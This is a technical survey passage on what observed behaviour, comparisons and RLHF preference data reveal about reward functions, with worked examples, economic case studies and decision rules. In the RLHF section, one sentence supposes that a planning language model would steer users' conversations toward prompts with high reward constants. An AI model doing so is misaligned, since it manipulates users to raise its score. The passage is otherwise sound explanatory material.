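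Together with the observed choices, the second set of restrictions rules out the usual scrap value of zero. If the scrap value were zero, the fixed cost would have to be 0.95, and a firm that entered when demand was low would earn 2 − 0.95 = 1.05 in its first period. That is more than the 0.5 it paid to enter, which contradicts the assumption that a firm never recovers its entry cost in the first period. The observed choices alone are consistent with a scrap value of zero, so a researcher who doubted the second set of restrictions could keep that value.

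Adding the third set of restrictions narrows these intervals only slightly. It reduces the polyhedron of rewards from two dimensions to one, but most of the extreme reward functions that determine the ends of the intervals remain. How much an assumption narrows the set of rewards can therefore be a poor guide to how much it narrows a prediction.

### Which export subsidy works best

The second half of the paper applies the method to real firms. In 2007 Sanghamitra Das, Mark Roberts and James Tybout compared three ways of encouraging Colombian manufacturers to export: paying a percentage of their export revenue, of the yearly fixed cost of exporting, or of the cost of starting to export. They found that payments on revenue produced the largest long-run gain in export revenue per peso of subsidy, followed by payments towards fixed costs and then payments towards entry costs. To reach this result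 they assumed that a firm recovers nothing when it stops exporting, and that entry and fixed costs don't vary with the firm's circumstances.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues repeat the comparison for 64 producers of knitted fabric between 1981 and 1991, but use the three sets of restrictions from the entry example. The subsidies cover 2% of export revenue, 28% of fixed costs and 25% of entry costs. The table gives the estimated gain in export revenue per peso.

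| Subsidy | Restriction 1 | Restrictions 1 and 2 | Restrictions 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export revenue | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Fixed costs | 11.6 to 17.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 11.9 to 12.6 |
| Entry costs | 6.1 to 13.2 | 7.9 to 12.9 | 8.9 to 9.4 |

The revenue subsidy has a single value because the researchers observe export revenue. They know how much a 2% subsidy would pay, so both the firms' response and the cost to the government are identified. The other two subsidies pay a percentage of unknown costs, so the researchers know neither how firms would respond nor how much the government would pay.

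Under the first set of restrictions alone, the fixed-cost subsidy could be better than the revenue subsidy or worse than the entry-cost subsidy. Under the second set, the revenue subsidy ranks first, but the order of the other two is undetermined. The full original ranking returns only under the third set. The ranking therefore holds under weaker assumptions than Das and her co-authors made, but it depends on the assumption that what a firm recovers when it stops exporting is the same in all circumstances.

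The reason is that this amount might be lower when export revenue is high. An entry subsidy would then encourage firms with low revenue to enter and leave repeatedly, while firms with high revenue would stay once they entered. More of the exporting would come from firms that sell a lot abroad, so each peso would bring in more revenue. The third set of restrictions rules this pattern out, but we can't tell whether it actually occurs among Colombian knitting mills from records of when they exported.

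Sampling error adds further doubt. Under all three sets of restrictions, the 90% confidence intervals are 13.5 to 18.0 for the revenue subsidy, 11.0 to 13.7 for the fixed-cost subsidy and 5.0 to 13.6 for the entry-cost subsidy. The last two intervals, which the study computed by subsampling, overlap. Even if every assumption is true, these data hardly establish that the fixed-cost subsidy is better than the entry-cost subsidy, although the overlap doesn't show that the two are equally good.

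### Rewards that depend on the next state

If the reward can also depend on the next state, a change in the environment can leave almost nothing to predict.

Suppose again that pressing "move" in A takes the agent to B with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in A. Rewards of −1 for arriving in B and 9 for staying in A average zero. If the probability of success falls to 0.8, the average reward becomes 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 9 = 1. With rewards of −100 and 900 instead, the old average is still zero but the new one is 100. We can get any new average without changing the old one by choosing the two rewards to fit.

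Skalse and colleagues prove that some reward function always has the same average rewards as the true one in the old environment, and has any chosen target numbers as its average rewards in the new environment wherever the transitions have changed. There is one target number for each state and action, and the result holds for any true reward function and any old and new transition probabilities. The proof needs only two linear equations for each state and action. One fixes the average of the next-state rewards under the old probabilities, and the other fixes it under the new ones. Both equations can hold at once because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

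If the transitions differ for every state and action, the rewards that fit the old data can imply any behaviour in the new environment. This holds whether the data come from optimal or softmax agents, and for any other data that can be computed from action values. Skalse and colleagues give the example of robots that learn in a simulator whose physics differs slightly from the real world's. They add that a correct prediction isn't guaranteed either if the new environment consists largely of states the agent could never reach before, and that the prediction will then depend mostly on how the learning algorithm selects among reward functions.

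The theorem places no limit on the size of the rewards, and small changes in the environment do harm only if the rewards are extreme. If the probability of success falls from 0.9 to 0.89, moving the average reward from 0 to 1 takes rewards of −10 for success and 90 for failure. If the observer knows that all rewards lie between −10 and 10, the average can move from 0 by at most 0.11. A nearly correct simulator may therefore still be useful to someone who can put credible limits on the rewards. Limits help less when an action leads somewhere it never led before, because the old data contain no information about the reward for that transition.

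Skalse and colleagues point out that the theorem also depends on the class of reward functions. If the reward depends only on the state and action, there is nothing to redistribute. In the swapped world, every button leads somewhere new. If rewards can depend on the next state, the agent could press "stay" with any probability in A and any probability in B. If they depend only on the state and action, the two probabilities must sum to 1. This narrower class rules out many combinations, but the observer still cannot make the prediction they wanted, because the probability in A alone could be anything.

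Using the narrower class also assumes something about what the agent cares about. In reinforcement learning, where a designer writes the reward function, the choice usually matters little, because extra states can record whatever the reward needs to depend on. An observer inferring someone else's rewards may have no data on such states. Skalse and colleagues note that leaving out the next state then means assuming that it doesn't affect the reward, which may not be true. The calculations for the swapped world assumed that the agent's rewards depend on which button it presses. If they depend instead on the state it arrives in, swapping the buttons only exchanges their labels, and the agent will press "stay" on 80% of its visits to A.

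## Data and assumptions that shrink the reward set

An observer who can't predict what the agent will do once its buttons are swapped can swap them and watch. Suppose the agent in the two-state world then presses "stay" on 70% of its visits to A. The log-odds of "stay" are log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, and the formula for the swapped world gives

−1.386 + 1.8D = 0.847, so D = 1.24

B is therefore worth 1.24 more to the agent than A. If we set r(A, stay) = 0, the other rewards are r(A, move) = 0.27, r(B, stay) = 1.51 and r(B, move) = 1.24. The plane of reward functions that fitted the old behaviour has shrunk to a line, along which all four rewards change by the same amount.

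A good way to judge new information is by the directions it removes from the set, meaning the reward changes that the old data allowed but the new data rule out. Watching the agent in the swapped world removed one of two directions.

### A second environment

Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two softmax agents that share a reward function but face different transitions or have different discount factors. The two agents can also be one agent that the observer watches twice. In each environment, the reward functions that fit form a flat set, and its directions are the shaping terms of that environment. A direction survives only if it is a shaping term in both, so there must be functions w and w̃ of the state with

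w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every s and a

where the tilde marks the second environment. Constant functions always solve these equations. If there are no other solutions, Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing, and the two policies together determine the reward function up to an added constant. With n states and k actions there are n × k equations in 2n unknowns, and the condition requires them to have rank 2n − 1. Two actions can be enough if they differ sufficiently in where they lead. The equations contain no rewards and no choice probabilities, so the observer can check them before watching the agent.

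Observing behaviour in more environments cannot reveal a constant added to every reward, because the constant leaves behaviour unchanged whatever the transitions are. To find it, the observer would need to see the reward or the value directly in at least one state.

Observing an agent with a second discount factor can shrink the reward set just as observing new transitions can. Suppose another agent has the same rewards but ignores the future. Its log-odds of staying in A equal the difference in immediate reward, −1.386 + 0.9D. If it stays on 43.3% of its visits, D is again 1.24. In the two-state world, any two different discount factors are enough. Different discount factors don't help if actions never affect the next state. For example, a person's choice of coat doesn't affect the weather, so we can't learn from it whether they prefer sun to rain, however patient they are.

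Environments that are formally different may still be too similar to be useful. Suppose that instead of swapping the buttons, someone makes every move fail 10% of the time. This pair of environments is value-distinguishing, but the agent would now stay on 20.0% of its visits to A under the reward function made of log-probabilities and 20.2% under the one that depends only on the state. The observer would need more than 100,000 visits to A before this gap reached two standard errors. After the button swap, the figures would be 20% and 80%. Cao and colleagues suggest measuring the problem by the ratio of the largest to the second-smallest singular value of the system of equations, since the smallest is always zero because rewards are determined only up to a constant. A large ratio means that small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the rewards.

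The second environment also lets the observer check whether one reward function fits both environments, because there are now four choice probabilities and only three unknowns, since the constant has no effect. For this agent, the probabilities of pressing "stay" in A and in B must sum to 100% after the swap. If they are 70% and 50%, no reward function fits both environments. The agent's rewards may have changed, or it may not have understood the rewiring.

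The check can't detect every false assumption. If rewards can depend on the next state, any two probabilities are possible after the swap, so the observer would learn nothing about the old rewards from the new behaviour. The reward set therefore narrows from a plane to a line only if we assume that pressing a button in a given state is worth the same wherever it leads.

When an agent makes no mistakes, its choices don't directly show how strong its preferences are, but an observer who designs the environments can still find ratios of reward differences. Cao and colleagues credit Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016) with showing that suitably chosen environments determine a reward on states up to a shift and a scale. For example, suppose an agent will spend the rest of its time in one of three states, x, y and z, with rewards 3, 2 and 0. The observer offers it y for certain, or a gamble that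 leads to x with probability p and to z otherwise. The agent takes the gamble only if p is above 2/3. By halving the range of possible switching points after each answer, the observer can locate this one to within 0.001 in ten offers. The switching point equals (r(y) − r(z))/(r(x) − r(z)), which stays the same if we add a constant to all three rewards or multiply them by a positive number.

### A known deadline

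A deadline changes an agent's problem at each step because fewer steps remain. Suppose an agent has the rewards found above and must stop after a fixed number of steps, with nothing to gain afterwards. It stays on 20% of its visits to A at every step before the last, and on 43.3% at the last step, when it has no future to consider. The difference between these two rates is enough to determine D without a second environment.

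In 2021, Kuno Kim and co-authors analysed tasks with a deadline in environments without randomness. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random transitions and to a known reward at the end. Both analyses require the reward function to stay the same at every step. The observer also needs many separate runs, since one long recording contains only one deadline.

Whether a deadline helps depends on how the states connect. In an environment without randomness, any deadline of at least d + 1 steps determines the reward up to a constant if the agent can remain in its starting state and can reach every other state within d steps. In the two-state world d is 1, so two steps suffice. If every button in this world were a "move" button, an agent that starts in A would always be in A on even steps and in B on odd ones. It could not choose to spend more time in one state and less in the other, so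 its choices would not show which it prefers. The ability to wait removes this restriction, and so do two routes back to the start whose lengths have no common factor. With random transitions, the sufficient condition also requires each state to have as many actions with linearly independent effects as it has possible next states.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

An assumption about the form of the reward can remove directions without any new data. If the reward depends only on the state, the observed choices have to satisfy n × (k − 1) equations in the n unknown state values, so this assumption can fail. The agent's original behaviour fits it, with D = 1.54. But with that value, the agent should press "stay" on 80% of its visits to A after the swap. If it presses "stay" on only 70%, the data from the second environment show that the assumption is false, which the original data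 could not show.

Even when a reward that depends only on the state fits the observed behaviour, the behaviour may leave more than an additive constant undetermined. Suppose every daytime state leads only to night-time states, and every night-time state only to daytime ones. An agent's choices show which days and nights it prefers, but not whether it prefers days to nights. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every daytime state and subtracting 1 from that of every night-time state changes the total discounted reward by the same amount on every path from a given start.

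Cao and colleagues give a condition that excludes such cases. They call two states linked if some third state can lead to either of them, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, and either the transitions are deterministic or the actions are varied enough in the sense above, behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant. Day and night states do not meet this condition because no state can lead to both. The result clarifies an earlier one by Justin Fu and co-authors, who did not state precisely what the actions have to do. The actions matter because, in an environment with only one, all states may be linked but the agent never makes a choice from which an observer could learn.

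If no state-only reward fits, Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares solution, which in one sense minimises the reward's dependence on the action. This selects one reward from the feasible set, but the state-only assumption still fails.

The table compares these kinds of information in the two-state world. Its second row is the anchor action that economists use.

| Added information | Free directions left | Can choices contradict it? |
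|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | No |
| Known reward for one action in each state | 0 | No |
| Reward depends only on the state | 1 | Yes |
| Same reward after the swap | 1 | Yes |
| Same reward up to a known deadline | 1 | Yes |

The anchor removes the most directions, but it is also the only added assumption that the data can never refute.

### Rewards that change rarely or share a few features

If the reward can change from one step to the next, the ambiguity grows with every step. With ten states, each step adds ten dimensions to the feasible set. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the simplest sequence of rewards that explains the behaviour of a softmax agent acting for a fixed number of steps, using two definitions of "simplest".

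One is the reward sequence with the fewest changes. The algorithm starts at the deadline and finds the longest final stretch of time that a single unchanging reward function can explain, testing each candidate stretch by checking whether a system of linear equations has a solution. It then begins a new stretch and works backwards to the start. Taking the longest stretch each time gives the exact minimum number of changes because a reward function that explains a stretch also explains every part of it, and because the values that states have at the end of a stretch never limit its length. If those values change, adding the same shaping term to the reward at every step of the stretch compensates. (The written proof adjusts the reward only at the last step, which would make it vary over time, but making the same adjustment at every step repairs the argument.) The algorithm runs in polynomial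 time, although most problems of this type are hard.

The other meaning is the smallest number of features. The reward at each step is a weighted sum of a few functions of the state and action, called features, and only the weights change over time. Neither the features nor the weights are known in advance. With ten states, four actions and 100 steps, there are 4,000 unknown rewards and 3,000 independent choice probabilities. Two features would reduce the unknowns to 80 feature values and 200 weights. In a matrix of the rewards with one column per step, the smallest number of features is the matrix's rank. Minimising rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise a convex substitute. They report that in simulated grid worlds both methods recover rewards that are easier to interpret and transfer better than those from existing methods.

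A search for the fewest changes always succeeds, because rewards that may change at every step can explain any behaviour. It finds the minimum number needed, but more may have occurred. Suppose the agent in the two-state world stays on 20% of its visits to A and 80% of its visits to B at every step, including the last. An unchanging reward equal to the log-probability of each action explains this, so the algorithm finds no changes. The same behaviour also fits an agent whose rewards depended only on its state until they changed at the last step. If a researcher instead assumes a limit, such as at most two changes, the data can refute that assumption.

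### Restrictions that bound the discount factor

Determining the rewards takes at least one more restriction if the observer doesn't know γ. Economic theory often supplies some. For example, a firm's profit should rise with the price of its product, and a cost should double when all input prices double. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* shows that such restrictions, combined with the observed choices, become polynomial equations and inequalities in γ. With n states and enough equations, at most n − 1 values of γ usually remain. Inequalities leave one or more intervals of possible values. The observer can check from the data whether the restrictions determine the rewards for each γ. Even if they don't, they may determine γ, and no anchor action is necessary.

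An assumption is informative only if it holds for some discount factors and fails for others. Suppose moving is worth 0 in both states of the two-state world. The observed choices then imply that staying is worth 1.386/(1 + γ) in B and the negative of that in A. Assuming that staying is worth more in B than in A rules out no discount factors, because this is true for every γ. Assuming that staying in B is worth at most 0.8 leaves only γ ≥ 0.73. If an observer assumed that it is worth at most 0.6, no discount factor below 1 would fit, and the data would refute the assumption.

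The paper applies the method to farmers' crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. In one group of fields, corn followed corn about 40% of the time, although rotating crops is common. If the only assumption is that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability, the identified set for the yearly discount factor on these fields is 0.681 to 0.848. Most studies of this kind fix the discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99, above that range.

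### Comparisons of recorded behaviour

Instead of watching an agent act, an observer can ask a person which of two recordings they prefer. The usual model for the answers is the Bradley–Terry model. If G₁ and G₂ are the discounted sums of the rewards in the two recordings, the person prefers the first with probability

exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

where β is large for a careful rater and small for a careless one. This is the softmax rule again, with β in place of 1/λ. The probability depends only on G₁ − G₂, so comparisons reveal only differences between sums of rewards. How much this leaves open depends on which recordings people compare.

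Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions fit the same observed behaviour when rewards may depend on the next state. The table shows which changes to the reward function leave that behaviour the same, leaving out changes to the reward for transitions that never appear in the data.

| What people compare | With Bradley–Terry noise, known β | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of any length | None | Scaling, and in some environments other changes that preserve order and keep zero at zero |
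| Whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state | The same shaping, scaling and possibly more |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories | Not studied | The same shaping and scaling |

Noisy comparisons of fragments determine every reward exactly, including the constant that behaviour cannot reveal. This is possible because fragments can differ in length. If β = 1 and people prefer one stay in B to an empty recording 73% of the time, the reward for that stay is 1. Adding a constant to all rewards would change this percentage. The result depends on people comparing one step with an empty recording, which they may find strange.

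Whole trajectories never end, so adding a constant to every reward changes all their totals equally. If all the recordings start in A, any shaping term also changes all the totals equally, and D stays unknown. If people also compare recordings that start in A with ones that start in B, the comparisons reveal any shaping unless its potential is the same in both states. In the two-state world, only the constant then remains undetermined.

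Raters can see how each action turned out, which gives them an advantage over an observer who sees only the agent's choices. Those choices depend only on the average of the rewards for failure and success, whereas a rater who compares a recording of a failed move with one of a successful move gives information about each reward separately.

Noisy answers can reveal more than perfect ones because the frequency of mistakes shows the size of a difference, as with softmax behaviour. But perfect answers can give some information about the relative sizes of rewards when fragments vary in length. With γ = 0.9, two stays in A beat one stay in B only if a stay in A is worth more than 1/1.9, or about 53%, of a stay in B. In some environments, such comparisons determine everything about the reward function except its scale.

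Noise helps the observer less in practice than in theory. If one recording is worth 10 more than another, a rater with β = 1 picks the worse one only about once in 22,000 comparisons. In a sample of 1,000 comparisons, the observer would probably see no mistakes and could not distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 20. The observer must also know β, just as an observer of a softmax agent must know λ.

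For many purposes these differences don't matter. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources of data suffice to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. Noise-free comparisons of recordings are an exception, because ranking the possible outcomes doesn't determine which risks are worth taking.

### Comparisons of language-model responses

Developers often train language models on comparisons, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model r(x, y), which scores response y to prompt x, to these choices, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey the statistical theory and point out that under the Bradley–Terry model only differences in reward are identifiable.

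Since people only compare responses to the same prompt, we can add a different constant c(x) to the rewards for each prompt without changing any comparison. Training usually maximises

average reward − τ × KL divergence from the reference model

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the response probabilities have moved from those of the model before this stage, and τ sets the penalty for moving. The best policy is

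π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/τ), so the policy stays the same. For instance, if the reference model gives two responses equal probability and τ = 1, rewards of 1 and 0 lead to probabilities of 73% and 27%. So do rewards of 101 and 100.

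A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), relies on the same cancellation. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + τ log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. DPO can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without training a separate reward model or calculating Z(x).

The constant for each prompt matters if someone compares scores across prompts. A reward of 3 for an answer about cooking and 1 for an answer about tax law doesn't show that the model is better at cooking. The argument also treats each prompt as independent of earlier responses, which Liu and colleagues note is a common simplification. In a longer conversation, a response can affect what the user asks next. A model that plans ahead would steer the conversation towards prompts with high constants, just as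 adding 5 to every reward in state B gives an agent in A a stronger incentive to go there.

### Missing comparisons

Comparisons determine the rewards up to one constant per prompt only if they connect all the responses. Suppose people compare response a with b, and c with d, but never compare across the two pairs. Even unlimited answers then leave a second constant free, which shifts the rewards of a and b relative to those of c and d. This constant changes the optimal policy. If the reference model gives all four responses equal probability, the rewards of a and c are 1 higher than those of b and d, respectively, and τ = 1, the probability that the trained model gives a or b can be anything between 0% and 100%. If we also assume that the rewards of b and d differ by at most 2, it lies between 12% and 88%. One more comparison, between b and c, would remove the ambiguity if people answered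 it often enough.

Real prompts have too many possible responses for people to compare them all. Reward models fill the gaps by assuming that the reward is a function of certain features, so that responses with similar features get similar scores. In the linear case, r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where φ lists the features and η their weights. The data determine η only in directions in which the features of compared responses differ. A feature such as the prompt's length has the same value for every response to a prompt, so the comparisons contain no information about its weight. If people compare only polite responses, the weight on politeness may be equally uncertain, even though it will matter once the trained model produces rude ones.

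Developers can choose comparisons to fill such gaps. Liu and colleagues give the information that one comparison contributes about η as

p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ

where p is the probability that people prefer the first response and Δφ is the difference in features. A comparison on which people split evenly contributes about 25 times as much as one on which they agree 99% of the time, if the difference in features is the same. Choosing comparisons this way resembles the choice of environments for the noise-free agent, whose most useful gambles were close to its switching point. It requires an estimate of p, however, which comes from the reward model that the developers are still trying to fit.

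### Raters who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all raters share one reward function. If they don't, the pooled answers may not determine even the sign of the average preference. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example with two groups. Suppose 70% of raters value a response at 1 more than the alternative, and 30% value it at 3 less. On average the response is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 relative to the alternative. But the share of raters who choose it is

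0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526

A standard reward model would convert 52.6% into a reward difference of about +0.1. If the minority disliked the response by 100 instead of 3, the average would be −29.3, but the model would still give the response a higher reward.

A population in which everyone values the response at 0.1 more than the alternative would also choose it 52.6% of the time, so no method could distinguish the two populations using this percentage alone. Asking each rater twice would help if their mistakes are independent. Raters would give the same answer both times in about 50% of cases in the uniform population and about 70% in the divided one. Many data sets don't allow this check because they contain only one answer per question or don't record who gave it.

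For a particular distribution of features, Aouad and colleagues show that the standard method recovers an average of the raters' preferences, weighted by the variance of each rater's answers. Raters with strong preferences answer consistently, so they get low weights. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that pooling people's answers amounts to choosing a rule for aggregating their preferences, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

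Aouad and colleagues recover the order of the average rewards by assuming that raters' preferences are distributed symmetrically around the average. If two responses are equally good on average, deviations in one direction balance those in the other, and raters split evenly. A majority therefore prefers whichever response is better on average. Their estimator fits a reward function that agrees with as many individual answers as possible, rather than one that matches the percentage of raters who prefer each response. It loses information about the size of the differences in reward. With linear rewards, its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons.

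The symmetry assumption fails in the two-group example, where the majority prefers the worse response. Data on that one pair could not reveal the failure. Data on three or more responses could contradict the assumption, if majorities preferred a to b, b to c and c to a. Aouad and colleagues also ran simulations without imposing symmetry, using artificial raters calibrated to real people. Their method reduced the share of comparisons on which the reward model disagreed with the population's average preference from 12% to 8%.

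Raters can also share a reward function but differ in how carefully they answer. The majority then still favours the better response, but the percentages no longer show by how much. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each rater a separate β, or even a separate reward function. They add that researchers first have to decide whether to estimate an average, the preferences of a subgroup or those of each individual, a choice that more data can't settle.

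### When two sources complement each other

Two data sources complement each other when each rules out some change to the rewards that the other allows. With unlimited data, a source adds nothing if the other already rules out all the same changes. For example, if β and λ are known, softmax behaviour adds nothing to noisy comparisons of whole trajectories from the same environment, because any change to the rewards that preserves the comparisons also preserves the behaviour.

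Softmax behaviour and noise-free choices between lotteries do complement each other. Suppose that an agent can press a safe button worth 0 or a risky one that succeeds 90% of the time. Future rewards don't matter, and λ = 1. The agent presses the risky button on 73% of occasions, so its average reward is 1:

0.9 r(success) + 0.1 r(failure) = 1

Rewards of 2 for success and −8 for failure fit the observed behaviour, but so do rewards of 1 for both. The agent also states, without noise, that it is indifferent between nothing and a lottery with a 0.8 probability of success and failure otherwise. Failure is therefore four times as bad as success is good. This statement determines the ratio of the two rewards and the behaviour determines the average reward, so only 2 and −8 fit both.

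Skalse and colleagues observe that most data sources from a single environment have similar ambiguities, and suggest that data from several environments would reduce them more effectively. For example, if all trajectories start in the same state, shaping does not change policies, comparisons or lotteries, so combining all three would not reveal D, but a single observation of the swapped world would.

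Every combination of data sources also assumes that they reflect the same reward function. This is plausible when they come from one agent, but less so when one person demonstrates a task and another judges recordings of it. If the two people want different things, there may be no reward function that fits both sources, or one may fit both by coincidence and describe neither person.

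## Choosing a policy or a reward from the set

Suppose someone has to choose between (5, 0) and (0, 4) for the person with two attributes before more data is available. The person's earlier choices show only that the advantage of (5, 0) lies in [−1, 2]. Taking (5, 0) could therefore leave the person worse off by up to 1, and taking (0, 4) by up to 2. Neither option is better for every weight that fits those choices, so the chooser needs a decision rule as well as data.

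### Rules for a single decision

The regret of a choice is the value of the best available option minus the value of the chosen one. The minimax-regret rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is (5, 0). Randomising can reduce the largest expected regret further. If the chooser takes (5, 0) with probability p, the expected regret is at most p when (0, 4) is better and at most 2(1 − p) when (5, 0) is better. These bounds are equal at p = 2/3, where the largest expected regret is 2/3. More generally, if the value of (5, 0) minus the value of (0, 4) can range from −l to u, then p = u/(l + u). This probability balances the two possible losses and is not the chance that (5, 0) is better.

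The maximin rule maximises the worst-case value instead of minimising the worst-case regret. When randomising is allowed, it chooses (5, 0) with probability 4/9, which gives the person 2.22 on average whatever the weights are. This rule is hard to apply to rewards inferred from behaviour. If a reward function stays in the set when any constant is added to every reward, the worst-case value of every policy is minus infinity. Regret avoids this problem because it is the difference between two policies' values, so the constant cancels.

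A Bayesian chooser takes (5, 0) if the expected value of θ1 is above 4/9. Someone who considers all values from 1/3 to 2/3 equally likely expects 0.5 and takes (5, 0). Someone who gives 0.4 a probability of 80% and 0.6 a probability of 20% expects 0.44, which is below 4/9, and takes (0, 4). Repeating the two observed choices would not settle the disagreement because, as in the survey with missing answers, the data can't change the relative probabilities of values inside the set.

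Many programs pick an arbitrary member of the set and act as if it were true, which here can lead to either option.

| Rule | Choice | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, no randomising | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Minimax regret, randomising | (5, 0) with probability 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Maximin, randomising | (5, 0) with probability 4/9 | 1.11 |
| Bayesian, all weights equally likely | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Bayesian, 80% on 0.4 and 20% on 0.6 | (0, 4) | 2 |
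| Arbitrary member | Either | 1 or 2 |

### Manski's planner

Economists studied this problem as one of choosing treatments for a population. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) credits Manski with first pointing out, in 2000, that a planner may have to decide when the data only partially identify the effect of a policy. In 2004 he proposed treating policy choice as a problem in Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory. Much of the work that followed uses regret, which *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) traces to Leonard Savage in 1951. A planner who faces the interval [−1, 2] can give one treatment to two thirds of the people and the other to the rest, instead of tossing a coin.

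Sampling error changes the minimax-regret rule. Suppose a planner uses an experiment from another town to decide on a treatment, and the treatment's true effects in the two towns may differ by up to k. Jörg Stoye derived the rule for this case in 2012. If k is small relative to the standard error, the planner should follow the sign of the estimate, as if the towns were identical. One explanation is that sampling error already makes the decision partly random. When k is larger, the planner should randomise, and the estimate should influence the decision less. When k is very large, the planner should ignore the experiment.

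Statisticians normally discard a rule if another does at least as well in every possible situation and better in some. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that no rule can be discarded this way in a large class of partially identified problems. In the same class, maximin often leads to rules that ignore the data, and infinitely many rules minimise worst-case regret. All of these minimax regret rules randomise for some data, and the paper identifies one that does so least. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) calls minimax regret a reasonable criterion when a prior is hard to form, which is more an argument from convenience than a proof that planners should use it.

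### Measuring what the data are good for

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) apply the minimax approach to rewards in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward function, such as "this policy is optimal" or "this step is worth 80% of that whole recording".

We can describe a use of the reward by what the user has to choose and by a loss L(r, x), which measures how bad it is to choose x if r is the true reward function.

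| Use | What the user chooses | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in a new environment | A policy | Shortfall from the best total reward there |
| Measuring a preference between two policies | A number | Error in the estimated difference |
| Reporting a reward function | A reward function | Distance from the true one |

The robust choice is the x that minimises the largest loss over the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli call this minimum the uninformativeness of the feedback for a given use. For the choice between (5, 0) and (0, 4), it is 2/3 if the chooser may randomise. If the task is to estimate the advantage of (5, 0), the best estimate is the midpoint, 0.5, and the uninformativeness is 1.5. The same data can therefore be adequate for one use and poor for another.

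This measures how much a choice could lose, whereas the test of Skalse and colleagues only checks whether all members of the set lead to the same result. Suppose only two reward functions fit the data, and they give actions a, b and c the values (1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 1, 0). The best action is a under the first and b under the second, so the data fail the test, but always taking a loses at most 0.1. Lazzati and Metelli, who use this example, suggest that mixing a and b equally would be even better, but that mixture loses 0.5 under the first reward function. The best mixture takes a about 91% of the time and loses at most about 0.09.

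### Why the best reward to report may not fit the data

An observer may have to provide a single reward function for somebody else to use in planning. In an earlier version of their work, *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli's (2025) main point was the counterintuitive claim that this reward function need not fit the data.

Suppose the feasible set contains the rewards (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5) for actions a, b and c, and everything on the line between them. Every member makes a or b a best action. If the observer reports a member, the planner may take a when b is worth 1 more, or b when a is worth 1 more. Reporting (0, 0, 1) gives a better guarantee even though it contradicts the data, because the planner will then take c and lose at most 0.5.

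A set's Chebyshev centre is the point whose greatest distance from the set's members is smallest. The centre of a convex set lies inside the set when distance is measured in a straight line, but may lie outside it under other measures of distance. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three rewards, where the feasible set is the solid with corners (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), and distance is the largest difference in any one reward. The point (0, 0, 0) is outside the solid but within 1 of every member, while every member is at least 4/3 away from some other member.

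If the loss behaves like an ordinary distance, reporting the centre can at most halve the worst loss of an arbitrary choice. For planning, the improvement can be much larger. When the observed behaviour is optimal, the feasible set contains constant reward functions, and a planner given one of these may choose any policy. In the same environment, a planner loses nothing if given a reward function that makes the observed policy the only optimal one.

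A reward function chosen in this way is suited only to the use it was chosen for. Anyone who read (0, 0, 1) as a description of the agent would conclude that it likes c best, but no reward function in the set ranks c first.

### Rob-ReL

Computing a robust choice can be hard, and no single algorithm handles every combination of feedback and use. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm Rob-ReL estimates how much an agent prefers one policy to another. It accepts demonstrations with a stated limit on the demonstrator's loss, and noise-free comparisons of recordings or of policies. To compare policies, the agent might watch several recordings of two other drivers and say who drives better.

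All these constraints are convex, and the difference in total reward between two policies is linear in the reward function, so the possible differences form an interval from m to M.

1. It estimates how often each policy takes each action in each state by counting in the recordings.
2. It explores the demonstrators' environments to estimate the transitions, because a demonstrator's loss depends on what the best policy there could have earned.
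3. It searches for the reward function that gives the smallest difference, m. It alternates between adjusting the rewards and raising the penalties on constraints that the current rewards violate. A second search finds M.
4. It returns the midpoint (m + M)/2 as the estimate and half the width, (M − m)/2, as the uninformativeness.

With high probability, the error is at most the true uninformativeness plus ε, and the reported uninformativeness is within ε of the true one. With S states, A actions and H steps, the number of recordings needed for each policy is at most of the order of

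SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²)

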